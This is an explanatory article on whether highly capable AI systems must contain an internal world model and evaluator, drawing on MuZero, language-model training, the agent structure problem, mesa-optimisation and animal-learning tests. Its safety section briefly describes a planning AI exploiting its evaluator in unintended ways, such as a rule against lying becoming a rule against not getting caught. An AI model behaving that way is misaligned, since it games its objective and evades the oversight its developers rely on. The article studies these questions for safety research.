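# Must every highly capable AI contain a predictive model and an evaluator?

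## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

In artificial intelligence, planning means predicting the results of several possible actions, comparing how good those results are, and choosing an action on that basis. A system that plans needs something that predicts results and something that scores them. Engineers have built both into some well-known AI systems, including programs that play chess and Go. They have built neither into large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which start out as predictors of text and now carry out long tasks in programming and mathematics. The question is whether any very capable AI must end up with internal structure that functions as a predictor and a scorer, even if nobody put it there. Versions of the claim that it must range from a weak one, that an observer could work out a prediction and a ranking from the system's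 behaviour, to a strong one, that the system contains two parts an engineer could swap out.

### A system built to plan

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a training program adjusts a system so that it collects more reward, a number that measures how well things went. A policy is the mapping from what a system has observed (and any goal someone gave it) to what it does next. Everything that acts has a policy, so knowing that a system has one doesn't reveal how it works inside. A predictive model, or world model, is anything in a system that carries information about what would follow from a given action in a given situation. An evaluator is anything in a system that ranks or scores situations, outcomes or plans and thereby affects what the system does. The most common evaluator is the value function, or critic, which is a learned estimate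 of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Value can be high long before any reward arrives, as in the chess position after a good sacrifice that brings no reward for twenty moves.

"World model" is the loosest of these terms. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and test actions on those models before acting. The team finds no consensus on what a world model is, and its own definition covers only the physical world. That definition is too narrow for a language model, whose situation may be a chess game in notation or a half-finished program.

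DeepMind's MuZero shows the parts side by side. AlphaZero, the program it grew out of, looked ahead through future positions using the rules of the game, which its programmers supplied. MuZero, as *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes it, learns a substitute for the rules. It consists of three learned functions and a search:

- A representation function h turns the observation o, say an image of a Go board, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers: s = h(o).
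- A dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action a, and returns an expected immediate reward and the next hidden state: (r, s′) = g(s, a).
- A prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy p, which marks the promising moves, and a value v, which estimates how things will turn out: (p, v) = f(s).

The search builds a tree of possible futures. Starting from the current hidden state, it follows a line of moves that have a high probability under p or have scored well so far. It uses g to add one more step at the end of the line, then uses the value there to update the scores of the earlier moves. After many such extensions, MuZero plays a move that the search visited often. Training then brings p closer to the search's choices, v closer to the results that followed, and r closer to the rewards received. So g is the predictive model, v and r supply the evaluation,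 and the tree search does the planning.

MuZero's hidden state does not have to resemble a board. The agent can, in the paper's words, "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". So even when designers deliberately include a predictive model, someone inspecting the network might not recognise it. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi, and outperformed earlier systems on a collection of Atari video games.

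Model-based reinforcement learning is learning from reward with an explicit predictive model that helps to choose or train actions. Model-free reinforcement learning has no built-in predictive model. In 2019, the MuZero paper still described model-free methods as far behind in games that demand precise lookahead.

### Two routes, three ways to choose

Suppose a walker stands at a junction. Route A leads to a café with probability 0.8 and to a park with probability 0.2. Route B leads to the café with probability 0.3 and to the park with probability 0.7. The café is worth 10 and the park 4. A planner holds all of these numbers and combines them:

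A: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

B: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

It takes route A. The four probabilities are its predictive model, and the 10 and the 4 belong to its evaluator.

A walker with stored values holds only two numbers, 8.8 for A and 5.8 for B, which it learned by averaging the rewards of many earlier walks. It compares them and takes A too. It has an evaluator, but nothing inside it represents a café or a park. A walker with a stored habit holds only the response "at this junction, take A", which grew stronger after walks that ended well. A habit can also store the results of earlier planning. Researchers call it amortised planning when training has stored the answer that planning would have given, so the system can produce it in one quick step.

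All three walkers take the same route, so an observer can tell them apart only when something changes. If the café closes for good and all three hear the news, the planner changes the café's worth from 10 to 0, gets 0.8 for A and 2.8 for B, and takes B on its next walk. The habit and the stored values still produce A, because only new walks can change them. If each walk brings the average reward for its route and moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards that reward, A's value takes five walks to fall below B's stored value of 5.8. B's value is also out of date by then, so the walker switches between the routes until both values have come down. If roadworks instead sent everyone on route A to the park, the planner would keep its scores and change its probabilities, making A worth 4 and leaving B at 5.8.

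Real systems mix the three. MuZero has something like a habit in p and a stored value in v, and its search uses both to choose which futures to simulate.

### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the terms above, it is a policy whose input is the text so far and whose output is the next token. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of an online course on training these models, lists the training stages in order: self-supervised learning on internet data, supervised fine-tuning on instructions, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

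In the first stage, usually called pretraining, the network guesses the next token across an enormous collection of text. The training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. The penalty depends only on the probability that the network gave to the right token. It is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.7 for 0.5. Since people wrote most of the text, pretraining is a form of imitative learning, which means learning to output what a demonstrator, usually a person, would output in the same context. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on examples of good answers to requests.

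Next, people compare answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model is clearly an evaluator, but it is separate from the language model, and the finished product runs without it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, uses another separate evaluator, the critic, which is also not needed after training. The critic estimates how much reward an answer will earn, and the training program makes answers that beat the estimate more likely. A newer method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is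 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The program then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in practice after rescaling these differences.

GRPO suits the last stage of training, where the reward comes from an automatic check. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the rivals of today's language models, describes how models practice on tasks with clear right answers, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs, adjusting after each failure and trying again. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI multiplied the amount of pretraining by a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and developers have since turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model.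 The Transformer article attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to the checkable tasks, but attributes most of what the models know to pretraining.

Models trained in this last stage usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one, so they can use the text as a scratchpad. A model can write down two approaches, follow each for a few lines and drop the worse one. That may well be planning, but no programmer wrote a routine that lists options and compares them. Pretraining supplied examples of people reasoning on paper, and reinforcement learning made such text more frequent where it led to answers that passed the check.

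Developers therefore never install a planner, or a critic that stays in the finished network. They can add one from outside, for instance by having a program collect twenty answers from the model and a scorer pick the best. The combined system then has an evaluator by design, but the question remains open for the network inside it. Researchers have to find out, by theory or experiment, whether training produces such structure there without anyone designing it.

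### From a forum post to a research problem

The question predates the success of language models. Scott Garrabrant, who works in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is, asked in a short post whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a reference page on the topic, dates the post to 2019. Garrabrant conceded that neither term had a proper definition. As a first attempt at defining "architecture", he suggested a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

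A giant look-up table seems to refute the idea. It lists a response for every possible history of observations, so it can copy any agent's behaviour without predicting anything. Garrabrant did not accept the counterexample, because something had to fill in the table, and perhaps only an agent-like process could. His version of the conjecture allows the architecture to be in the program, in the program's causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to someone's attention. His version could therefore hold for a language model that contains no planner, because the people who wrote its training text do plan.

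John Wentworth made the question part of *Selection Theorems*, his programme for proving what kinds of agent a process such as training or evolution tends to select. In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise theorem and a proof, or for a disproof along with a proof of a weaker but worthwhile statement. The theorem was meant to show that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of their possible states, it very likely has an internal world model and a search process.

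Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, specified what would earn the money. He added that the steering must be robust. He used "search" to mean a subsystem that accepts a problem from a fairly broad range, returns a plan, and exchanges nothing else with the rest of the system. It did not have to try out actions one after another. A proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts would not qualify, which ruled out several famous theorems in advance.

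Alex Flint answered with an agent designed so that any such search for parts would fail. The agent keeps a plan, and at each step it draws a new batch of possible world models and scores each by how well it fits the data. It then improves the plan slightly for each model, in proportion to that model's score. In the long run it should arrive at the same plan as an agent with an explicit world model, but its memory never holds a model that represents what it believes overall. Flint acknowledged that his agent would generally need more computation. He thought the interesting result would be a proof that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning separate.

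Two years later, the problem still had no exact statement. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) divides the hypothesised structure into a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values, but says it does not offer a theorem or even a conjecture. In one of its examples, the rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the exit of a maze without loops, with no model and no planning. Any theorem therefore has to assume environments varied enough that such rules fail. Formal work continues, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* offers proofs that agents must have world models to perform well on average under uncertainty.

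Steven Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) made language models central to the dispute. Byrnes studies a hypothetical "brain-like" AI, which he describes as more or less an actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning agent. The actor is the policy, the critic is the value function, and both use a predictive model. He argues that language models are profoundly different because they get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people. But he still expects that any AI able to go far beyond human data will have to search for actions that bring about outcomes it prefers.

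### Why the answer matters for safety

Safety researchers developed many of their concerns with planning agents in mind. An agent that searches for whatever its evaluator scores highly may find ways to score well that its makers never wanted. In Byrnes's example, a rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught. If every highly capable AI contains a predictor and an evaluator that together drive its choices, these concerns also apply to language models, however developers trained them. If imitation can produce a highly capable AI without that structure, researchers need to make a separate argument for each kind of system. Where the structure does exist, researchers could also look for the place where the system represents its goals, and perhaps change them.

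Wentworth built a proposal on that last possibility. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) assumes that researchers have good interpretability tools, meaning methods for reading what goes on inside a network. It also assumes that the AI has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search that can be given different targets. Under the plan, which Wentworth called "Just Retarget the Search", researchers would locate both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. He expected that they would have to repeat this during training, before a badly aimed system could form. He did not think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also noted that the plan fails if no such search exists, though the system might then be less dangerous to begin with.

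Commenters on Wentworth's post objected to the second assumption. One doubted that the systems that matter will contain a retargetable search, since a network that can perform 10^15 operations cannot look through 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the selection happens in whatever proposed those plans, and giving the comparison a new target doesn't change the proposer. Wentworth replied that a general search can make its own shortcuts. A search through a maze, for example, can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide, whatever the start and finish. Another commenter brought up the chess engine Stockfish, whose speed depends on rules of thumb that only help with winning. Those rules and its table of solved endgames would be useless if its goal were to end up with as many pawns as possible. The reply was that AIs that specialised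 would not be general intelligences, and that most of the danger comes from general ones.

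## What would count as the same structure, and how could one test for it?

Whether a search can accept a new target depends on how the system works inside, and two systems can behave identically while working differently. *Behavior versus structure*, a companion page to *Agent structure problem*, gives simple examples. The formulas x + x and 2x return the same number for every x, but one adds and the other multiplies. Quicksort and bubblesort put any list in the same order by different steps. The difference matters for safety because researchers can test only some inputs, and what a system does on the rest depends on its mechanism.

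### Three claims

The weak claim is about behaviour. It holds for a system if an observer could watch what it does in various situations and infer a set of predictions and a ranking of outcomes that together account for its choices.

The middle claim is about mechanism. It holds if the system has internal states that predict the consequences of its options and internal states that score those consequences, and both cause its behavior.

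The strong claim adds that the predictor and the evaluator are separable parts. An engineer could replace the evaluator to make the system pursue a new goal with its old knowledge, or replace the predictor and keep the goal.

A system can satisfy the weak claim and fail the middle one. Suppose a walker has a stored habit for each of a thousand junctions, and each habit picks the turn that planning would have picked. An observer could reconstruct much of the town and of the walker's tastes from these choices, but nothing inside the walker represents a street or a café.

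MuZero satisfies the middle claim by design, but it is a doubtful case for the strong one. Its dynamics function and prediction function are separate, but both rely on a hidden state whose encoding developed as they were trained together. If an engineer replaced one copy's prediction function with that of another copy, trained separately on the same game, the combination would probably fail. Giving MuZero a new goal might fail too, because training only pushes the hidden state to keep information that helps predict moves, values and rewards in the original game. One contributor to *Decomposing agency*, an online discussion of how to divide an agent into parts, expects that arbitrary combinations of parts will generally work less well than parts that adapted to each other, because some kinds of knowledge suit some goals better than others.

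*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* makes separability more precise with a Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that carries all the information passing between one part of a system and the rest. For the search, the blanket consists of the goal that goes in and the plan that comes out. Anyone who knows both should learn nothing more about the rest of the system by studying the inside of the search. Wentworth was less sure about the world model's interface, but he thought the model would probably take in observations and answer queries from the search, and that a goal would contain pointers into the model. The goal of reaching the café, for example, has to refer to whatever stands for the café in the model. A random fault, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit inside the model, doesn't violate the condition as long as it brings in no information.

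### Lookup tables

The giant lookup table can fully satisfy the weak claim, since its entries may match a perfect planner's choices, but it fails the other two claims.

Such a table would be too large to build. A language model with 50,000 possible tokens and a context of only 100 tokens can receive 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different full-length inputs, and the table needs a row for each. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) makes a similar calculation for conversation in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay on consciousness that discusses the philosopher Ned Block's version of the table. Covering every conversation of twenty ten-word remarks, with a vocabulary of 850 words, takes 7.6 × 10^585 entries. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so no language model is a complete table.

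A system that passes every test could still be a table of the inputs that people have tried. Testing alone can't exclude this, but *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* shows that it can be excluded if the tester also knows the program's length. A table grows with each entry, while a program that computes the function stays the same length however many inputs it handles. Even with the most efficient coding, a table with N cells, all different, takes at least N log₂ N bits. A thousand tests fill 2,000 cells, one for each input and one for each output, which need about 22,000 bits. A 20,000-bit program that passes all the tests must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole answers. For a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters, the same formula requires about 200 billion tests.

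This excludes only programs that are nothing but a lookup table. In the discussion under the post, its author describes a program that finds the last digit of a number and looks up that digit's square in a ten-row table. One commenter remarked that almost all real programs mix calculation and lookup in a similar way.

Language models may do so too. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* pictures a model as an enormous collection of short computations that it selects and chains together. This was meant to explain how language models can be so capable without seeming to pursue goals ruthlessly. Commenters objected that short computations can add up to long ones, because a model can reread its own text and use internal states from earlier in the text. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) offers a testable version, in which a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training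 data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If that is right, a task's rarity should predict failure better for models than for people. Chess with altered rules is one rare task. But failure there wouldn't prove the absence of a planner, because a planner with a poor model of the new rules would also play badly.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* suggests two ways to exclude lookup tables from a theorem. The theorem could cover only programs below a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough to allow a real agent. Or it could require good performance in a wider range of environments, which a finite table would not have enough rows to cover. The post also treats agent structure as a matter of degree, with perhaps 0 for a table and 1 for an ideal agent. The hope is to find a formula that calculates the minimum agent structure a network could have from its size,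 running time and performance.

### Wasps, evolution and causal history

Garrabrant dealt with the table by counting whatever process produced or selected it. Yudkowsky had used the same reasoning about consciousness. Almost all possible tables produce gibberish, so if one produces humanlike conversation, something must explain why we have that table and not another. If somebody computed its entries from a human brain, the table passes on that brain's conversation, much as a telephone does. If somebody instead picked it from a huge number of random tables, the conversation comes from whatever did the picking.

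In the standard account, a Sphex wasp leaves its paralysed prey at the entrance of its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch the prey. If an experimenter moves the prey a short distance during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and it will repeat this many times. The routine looks like foresight only if nobody interferes. A commenter asked Garrabrant whether the wasp was an agent, or part of a larger agent that included its ancestors and had done its searching over many generations. Garrabrant wanted a definition of agency broad enough to include evolution, though he thought evolution might rank low on a spectrum of agent-likeness.

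The conjecture becomes trivial if anything that carries information about the world counts as a world model and any process that yields information about outcomes counts as a search, because every system that reliably brings about an outcome then has both. Another commenter tried to specify what agent-like behaviour requires and noticed that the theorem became more trivial with each step towards precision. The extension also makes the question much less useful for safety. The wasp can't consult its ancestors when an experimenter plays a new trick on it, and a language model that got its answers from people who planned can't send a new problem back to those people. To predict what the model will do, researchers need to know what is inside it when it chooses.

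Natural selection is a hard case. One could say that DNA carries information about the environment and that selection favours variants that do well in it, so the weak claim is plausible. But it is hard to point to a state that predicts what a mutation will do before it has been tried on living organisms. A contributor to *I used to define "agent" as "both a searcher and a controller"* calls evolution an optimiser but not an agent, partly because it is spread out and has no clear boundary. The question is difficult even for a single bacterium. In AXRP's *15* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth noted that the available models of *E. coli* are simple dynamical systems with a few feedback loops, and that researchers have no way to extract goals or a world model from them, even though it is natural to say that the bacterium wants the sugar it swims towards.

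### Modelling and planning mixed together

Alex Flint's agent, which draws and scores a new set of world models at every step, is a harder case. The weak claim holds, because the agent eventually reaches the same plan as one with an explicit model. The middle claim arguably also holds, because the temporary models predict consequences and their scores change the plan. The strong claim is doubtful, because an engineer would find no stored model to replace.

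The goal is easier to find in this version because the program still contains a rule for deciding when one plan is better than another, which someone could locate and change. Flint suspected that he could mix modelling and planning further, until nobody could say objectively whether the program was forming a world model. If he is right, the fact that a program reaches good plans doesn't show that it has separate parts.

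Limits on computation might still favour predictive models and evaluators. Flint described a computer that sends out simple robots every day, keeps those that collected the most of some resource, and makes more like them. The computer has no obvious predictor or planner. To speed up the process, engineers could use video from the robots to train a network that predicts how well any set of instructions would work, then search for instructions with high predicted performance. The improved system has a clear world model and a clear search. But Flint thought this might be only one of several architectures.

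### Recovering a model from behaviour

One way to test for structure is to treat the system as a black box and infer the structure from its choices. *General agents need world models* (2025) describes how a model, a goal and a policy constrain each other. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to find the goal. The paper adds the remaining case, using a policy and its goal to identify the model.

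An observer who knows only the policy has a harder problem, because different probabilities and preferences can lead to the same choice. A walker who takes route A may have the probabilities and preferences of the original two-route example. But suppose the walker has the probabilities reversed, so that A leads to the café with probability 0.3 and B with 0.8, and values the park at 10 and the café at 4. Route A is then worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 and route B is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, so this walker also takes A. Watching the walker in more situations helps, but the observer still has to get some assumption about the goal or the beliefs from elsewhere.

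A successful recovery supports only the weak claim, because the observer's method uses just the system's answers. A lookup table with the same answers would produce the same recovered model.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers with access to the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, can train a small classifier called a probe to read some quantity from them. For a network that receives a chess game as a list of moves, they might train a probe to identify which piece is on each square. If the probe succeeds on games that were not in its training data, the activations contain information about the board.

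A probe may succeed because it has learned to work out the board itself. The list of moves determines the position, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from the moves even if the network had merely passed them along. Researchers therefore prefer very simple probes, often ones that can only take a weighted sum of the activations. They also train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, to see how well it does without that network having been trained. If the probe does much better on the trained network, that suggests the network learned to represent the board.

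Even then, the network may not use it. The walker with a habit could know where route A leads and still choose it out of habit. A probe would find that knowledge, but the knowledge would not affect the choice, so the middle claim would fail.

Interventions address this by changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. If researchers found where a walker represents the café's worth, they could lower the represented value from 10 to 0 and see whether the walker switches to B. A switch would show that these activations affect the choice, but not how, because the same activations might also carry a direct signal for "take B". A large change can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use and disrupt its behaviour for unrelated reasons.

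More detailed predictions make the test more informative. In this example, the planner should keep to A as long as the café is worth more than the park, which is worth 4. Lowering the café's worth to 5 should therefore change nothing, while lowering it to 3 should make the planner switch to B. If researchers also lower the park's worth to 2, the planner should go back to A. A crude signal for "take B" is unlikely to reproduce this pattern. Such interventions provide the most direct evidence for the middle claim, but researchers have to guess what the network represents before they can predict the results.

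### Swapping the goal

To test the strong claim, researchers need a different experiment, in which they give the system a new goal and see whether it can apply what it already knows. This is close to a test of Wentworth's definition of search, which requires the search to accept a fairly broad range of goals. If researchers can find the evaluator inside the network, they could set the new goal by replacing it, as in Wentworth's plan to retarget the search. *Defining agents* suggests that a method for detecting agents would probably also locate their values.

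Giving the new goal in words is easier, but the result is harder to interpret. A system trained on many goals may have stored a response for each, as a lookup table could if the goal were part of its input. So the new goal has to be one that training did not cover, and the system has to pursue it well before any further training. A failure is also ambiguous, because the system may have no separate evaluator, or it may have one along with a predictor that ignores everything irrelevant to the old goal.

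### Devaluing an outcome

Psychologists developed a test for animals that doesn't require looking inside them. It works like closing the café in the two-route example. When the café closes, the planner switches to B at once (2.8 against 0.8), while the walker with a habit still takes A.

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the laboratory version as the traditional gold standard. A rat learns to press two levers, each of which delivers pellets of a different flavour. The experimenters then devalue one flavour, for example by making the rat ill after it eats those pellets away from the levers. When the rat returns to the levers, neither delivers any pellets. If they did, the rat could learn from experience that one lever now brings something unpleasant, and even a habit would change. If the rat avoids the lever for the devalued flavour, it must have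 some representation of what that lever delivers. The other lever serves as a control, since a rat that had merely lost its appetite would press both less.

Rats often pass this test early in training and fail it later. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, experimenters reduced the value of a food by letting 13 rats eat their fill of it. The rats responded to the change after one training session, but quickly became insensitive to it with further training. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* reports no significant effect of devaluation in any of three groups after extended training.

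In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats ate far fewer sucrose pellets after the pellets became associated with illness. When lever presses produced no pellets, these rats still pressed about as much as rats whose pellets had kept their value, and they still chose the correct lever for each signal. When the pellets returned, they pressed less than the other rats. They evidently disliked the pellets, but this did not affect their pressing until they encountered the pellets again.

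Akam and colleagues add that devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive behaviour depend on different sets of brain regions. One animal can therefore have both kinds of control, and a failed test may only show which kind controlled a well-practised action. Similarly, an AI that fails such a test on a task it has practised millions of times may still plan when it meets something unfamiliar.

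Passing the test doesn't prove that a system plans, either. The successor representation, an idea from reinforcement learning that neuroscientists have adopted, passes without looking ahead step by step. For each situation s, it stores how much time the agent can expect to spend in every possible situation s′ from then on, with later visits counting for less. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* gives the resulting value as

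V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where M(s, s′) is the expected time in s′, R(s′) is the reward there, and the sum runs over all s′. An agent can learn M by model-free methods from its own experience. When the rewards change, it only has to combine the old M with the new R.

The weakness arises because M merges all the steps into one total. *Reward Bases* derives it as M = I + γT + γ²T² + …, where T contains the probabilities of single steps, I is the identity matrix (which counts the present moment) and γ is the discount on later visits. Suppose that route A now passes through a square before it reaches the café or the park, and that there is no discount. The walker has stored 0.8 for the café and 0.2 for the park under "take A at the junction". If the café closes, the walker recalculates and takes B, as the planner does. But suppose the café stays open, and the walker happens to visit the square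 and finds that every path from it now leads to the park. A planner combines the two steps, values A at 4 and takes B, which it values at 5.8. The walker corrects its entry for the square but not its entry for the junction, so it still values A at 8.8.

The successor representation therefore satisfies the middle claim but only part of the strong one. An engineer can replace its rewards freely, but its predictions are based on the agent's old behavior, so they may be wrong for an agent that pursues the new rewards. People have a similar weakness. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues in which participants had difficulty adjusting to changed transitions.

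*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task that separates the two kinds of change. Participants see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting stimuli, which they have not seen since the swap. A planner can handle both changes. An agent with a successor representation can handle swapped rewards, but if the stimuli are swapped, it must relearn what follows each starting stimulus.

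### The two-step task

Devaluation produces few measurements, so neuroscientists wanted a task that could distinguish planning from habit over a long series of choices. In the two-step task, a participant first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a red screen and right to a blue one, but on 30% of trials the destinations are swapped. Each screen offers two more options, whose chances of reward drift between 0.25 and 0.75.

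The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose the participant chooses left, unexpectedly arrives at the blue screen and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner credits the choice that came before the reward, so it becomes more likely to choose left again. A planner raises its estimate of the blue screen's value, and since right is the usual way to get there, it becomes more likely to choose right. Researchers can look for these patterns by counting how often participants repeat their first choice after each kind of trial. People who have heard how the task works show signs of planning, possibly mixed with model-free learning.

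Akam and colleagues simulated several kinds of learner and found that planning gave no advantage over model-free learning in the original version of the task. Their planner won on 55.7% of trials and their model-free learner on 55.8%, while random choice wins half the time. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning doesn't improve accuracy. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version, with 80% common transitions and a single option on each screen. One screen gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped from time to time. In this version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

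But in this version the model-free learner also showed the pattern that researchers treat as the sign of planning. When it chose the better side, it usually already strongly preferred that side. Such choices tend to produce a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. The learner often repeated its choice after those trials because of this earlier preference. The false sign of planning disappeared when the statistical analysis included a term for whether the choice was correct.

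Two other simulated learners that did not plan still looked much like planners under the improved analysis. One used the last trial as a cue and learned rules such as "after a reward on the red screen, choose left", with no representation of where left leads. The other estimated which screen was currently better and applied a fixed rule to pick a side. Both won more often than the ordinary model-free learner, so animals with a lot of practice have an incentive to pick up such strategies.

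Language models get far more practice than laboratory animals, and training could give them similar shortcuts. Changing which screen each choice usually leads to would reveal these fixed rules. If left started to lead mostly to the blue screen, and the participant learned this just by watching, a planner would reverse its choices at once. A learner with the rule "after a reward on the red screen, choose left" would keep following it until it had missed enough rewards to change the rule.

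## Why might great capability require prediction and evaluation?

Devaluation and the two-step task each test one learner at a time. Some researchers think they can predict the result for any sufficiently capable AI without testing it, based on what hard tasks require or what training tends to produce. Their arguments are informal, and critics reject at least one premise of each.

### Success that chance can't explain

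Suppose a job takes 100 steps with ten options at each step, and a billion of the possible sequences would complete it. An AI that picked its steps at random would succeed about once in 10^91 attempts. Byrnes builds an argument on this kind of improbability in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. If an AI can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new branch of science, it is hard to dispute that something must be picking out the rare actions that work.

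Byrnes then claims that only two kinds of selection work in practice. One is imitating people, and the other is consequentialism, his term for searching for actions that achieve the AI's goals. He doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond what people already know, so he expects the most capable AIs to rely on consequentialism.

Readers asked Byrnes how he knew that there were only two methods. He admitted that conventional programming can also achieve impressive things, though he doesn't expect it to produce superintelligence. He added that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a fair reason to doubt that a third method exists, but it doesn't rule one out.

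Evolution looks like a third method, since it produced eyes and wings without imitating anyone. A commenter classed it as consequentialist learning on a very slow timescale, in which the consequence is reproduction or death and each lifetime yields at most one bit of information, or a few bits by another commenter's estimate. This classification keeps the number of methods at two, but only by broadening consequentialism to include a process that doesn't have to predict anything.

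Learned habits and stored heuristics (rules of thumb) raise the same problem. Byrnes counts both reinforcement learning and planning as consequentialism. In one of his examples, a mathematician tries a proof strategy, fails, and becomes less likely to try it on similar problems. The walker with a stored habit learned in much the same way. An AI's success could therefore come entirely from selection by consequences even if the AI contains only habits, because the training program did the selecting.

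Byrnes's conclusion about the finished AI depends on a further premise, that selection must continue after its developers stop training it. He argues that an AI that invents new fields without human help must decide which of its new ideas to keep, and he expects errors to accumulate if it keeps whatever seems right. One commenter suggested that a model could reason at length, write up its conclusions and train on them. Byrnes replied that some conclusions would be wrong, and the model would become more confident in those and build on them in the next round.

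Another commenter noted that people learn from observations simply because they find them surprising, which is neither imitation nor obviously the pursuit of an outcome. Learning from surprise can improve a predictive model, but an AI that learned this way would still need something to turn its predictions into decisions.

### One search instead of many rules

Another argument starts from the kind of program that training tends to find. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls that network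 a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser has an evaluator by definition. If it searches over plans it has not yet tried, it also needs some kind of predictive model to score them.

The compression argument has two premises. The first is that a search is a short way to describe complicated behaviour. Chess has far too many positions to list a reply to each, but a single tree-search procedure guided by heuristics plays well in all of them. The second is that training favours networks with short descriptions. If both hold, training on a complicated task should tend to produce a network that searches.

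Training could produce a general procedure even if the task never varied. Suppose training uses a single maze with 10,000 junctions, each with two exits. Storing the route takes up to 10,000 bits. If a general path-finding procedure takes only 2,000 bits, a training process that favours short descriptions might find that instead, and the network would then solve mazes it had never seen. A general procedure offers no saving when a task has no common structure, as when a network has to learn random labels. Simple tasks don't need one either. For example, a few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

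One objection to the first premise is that a short search program is usually slow. Practical searches depend on shortcuts, and a separate set for every kind of problem would make the program long again. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, answers with the example of a colleague whose jobs included building a prototype of an office, moderating online debates and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. The colleague did many of these things only once, so he can't have learned a new set of shortcuts for each.

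Wentworth's maze search, which ignores the walls to get a rough guide, uses a general method called problem relaxation, and he thinks people often use it too. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first look only for a free hour, then choose a shop near wherever they will be, then check that the frozen food will get home in time. A busy person can also start with the calendar when planning a holiday or a workout, because they are short of time whatever their goal.

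Searches also break problems into smaller ones of the same kind. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco. If its search accepts any start and finish, the program can use the same code for the parts as for the whole. Wentworth concludes that pressure for short programs favours a search that can take many goals over one with a single goal built in.

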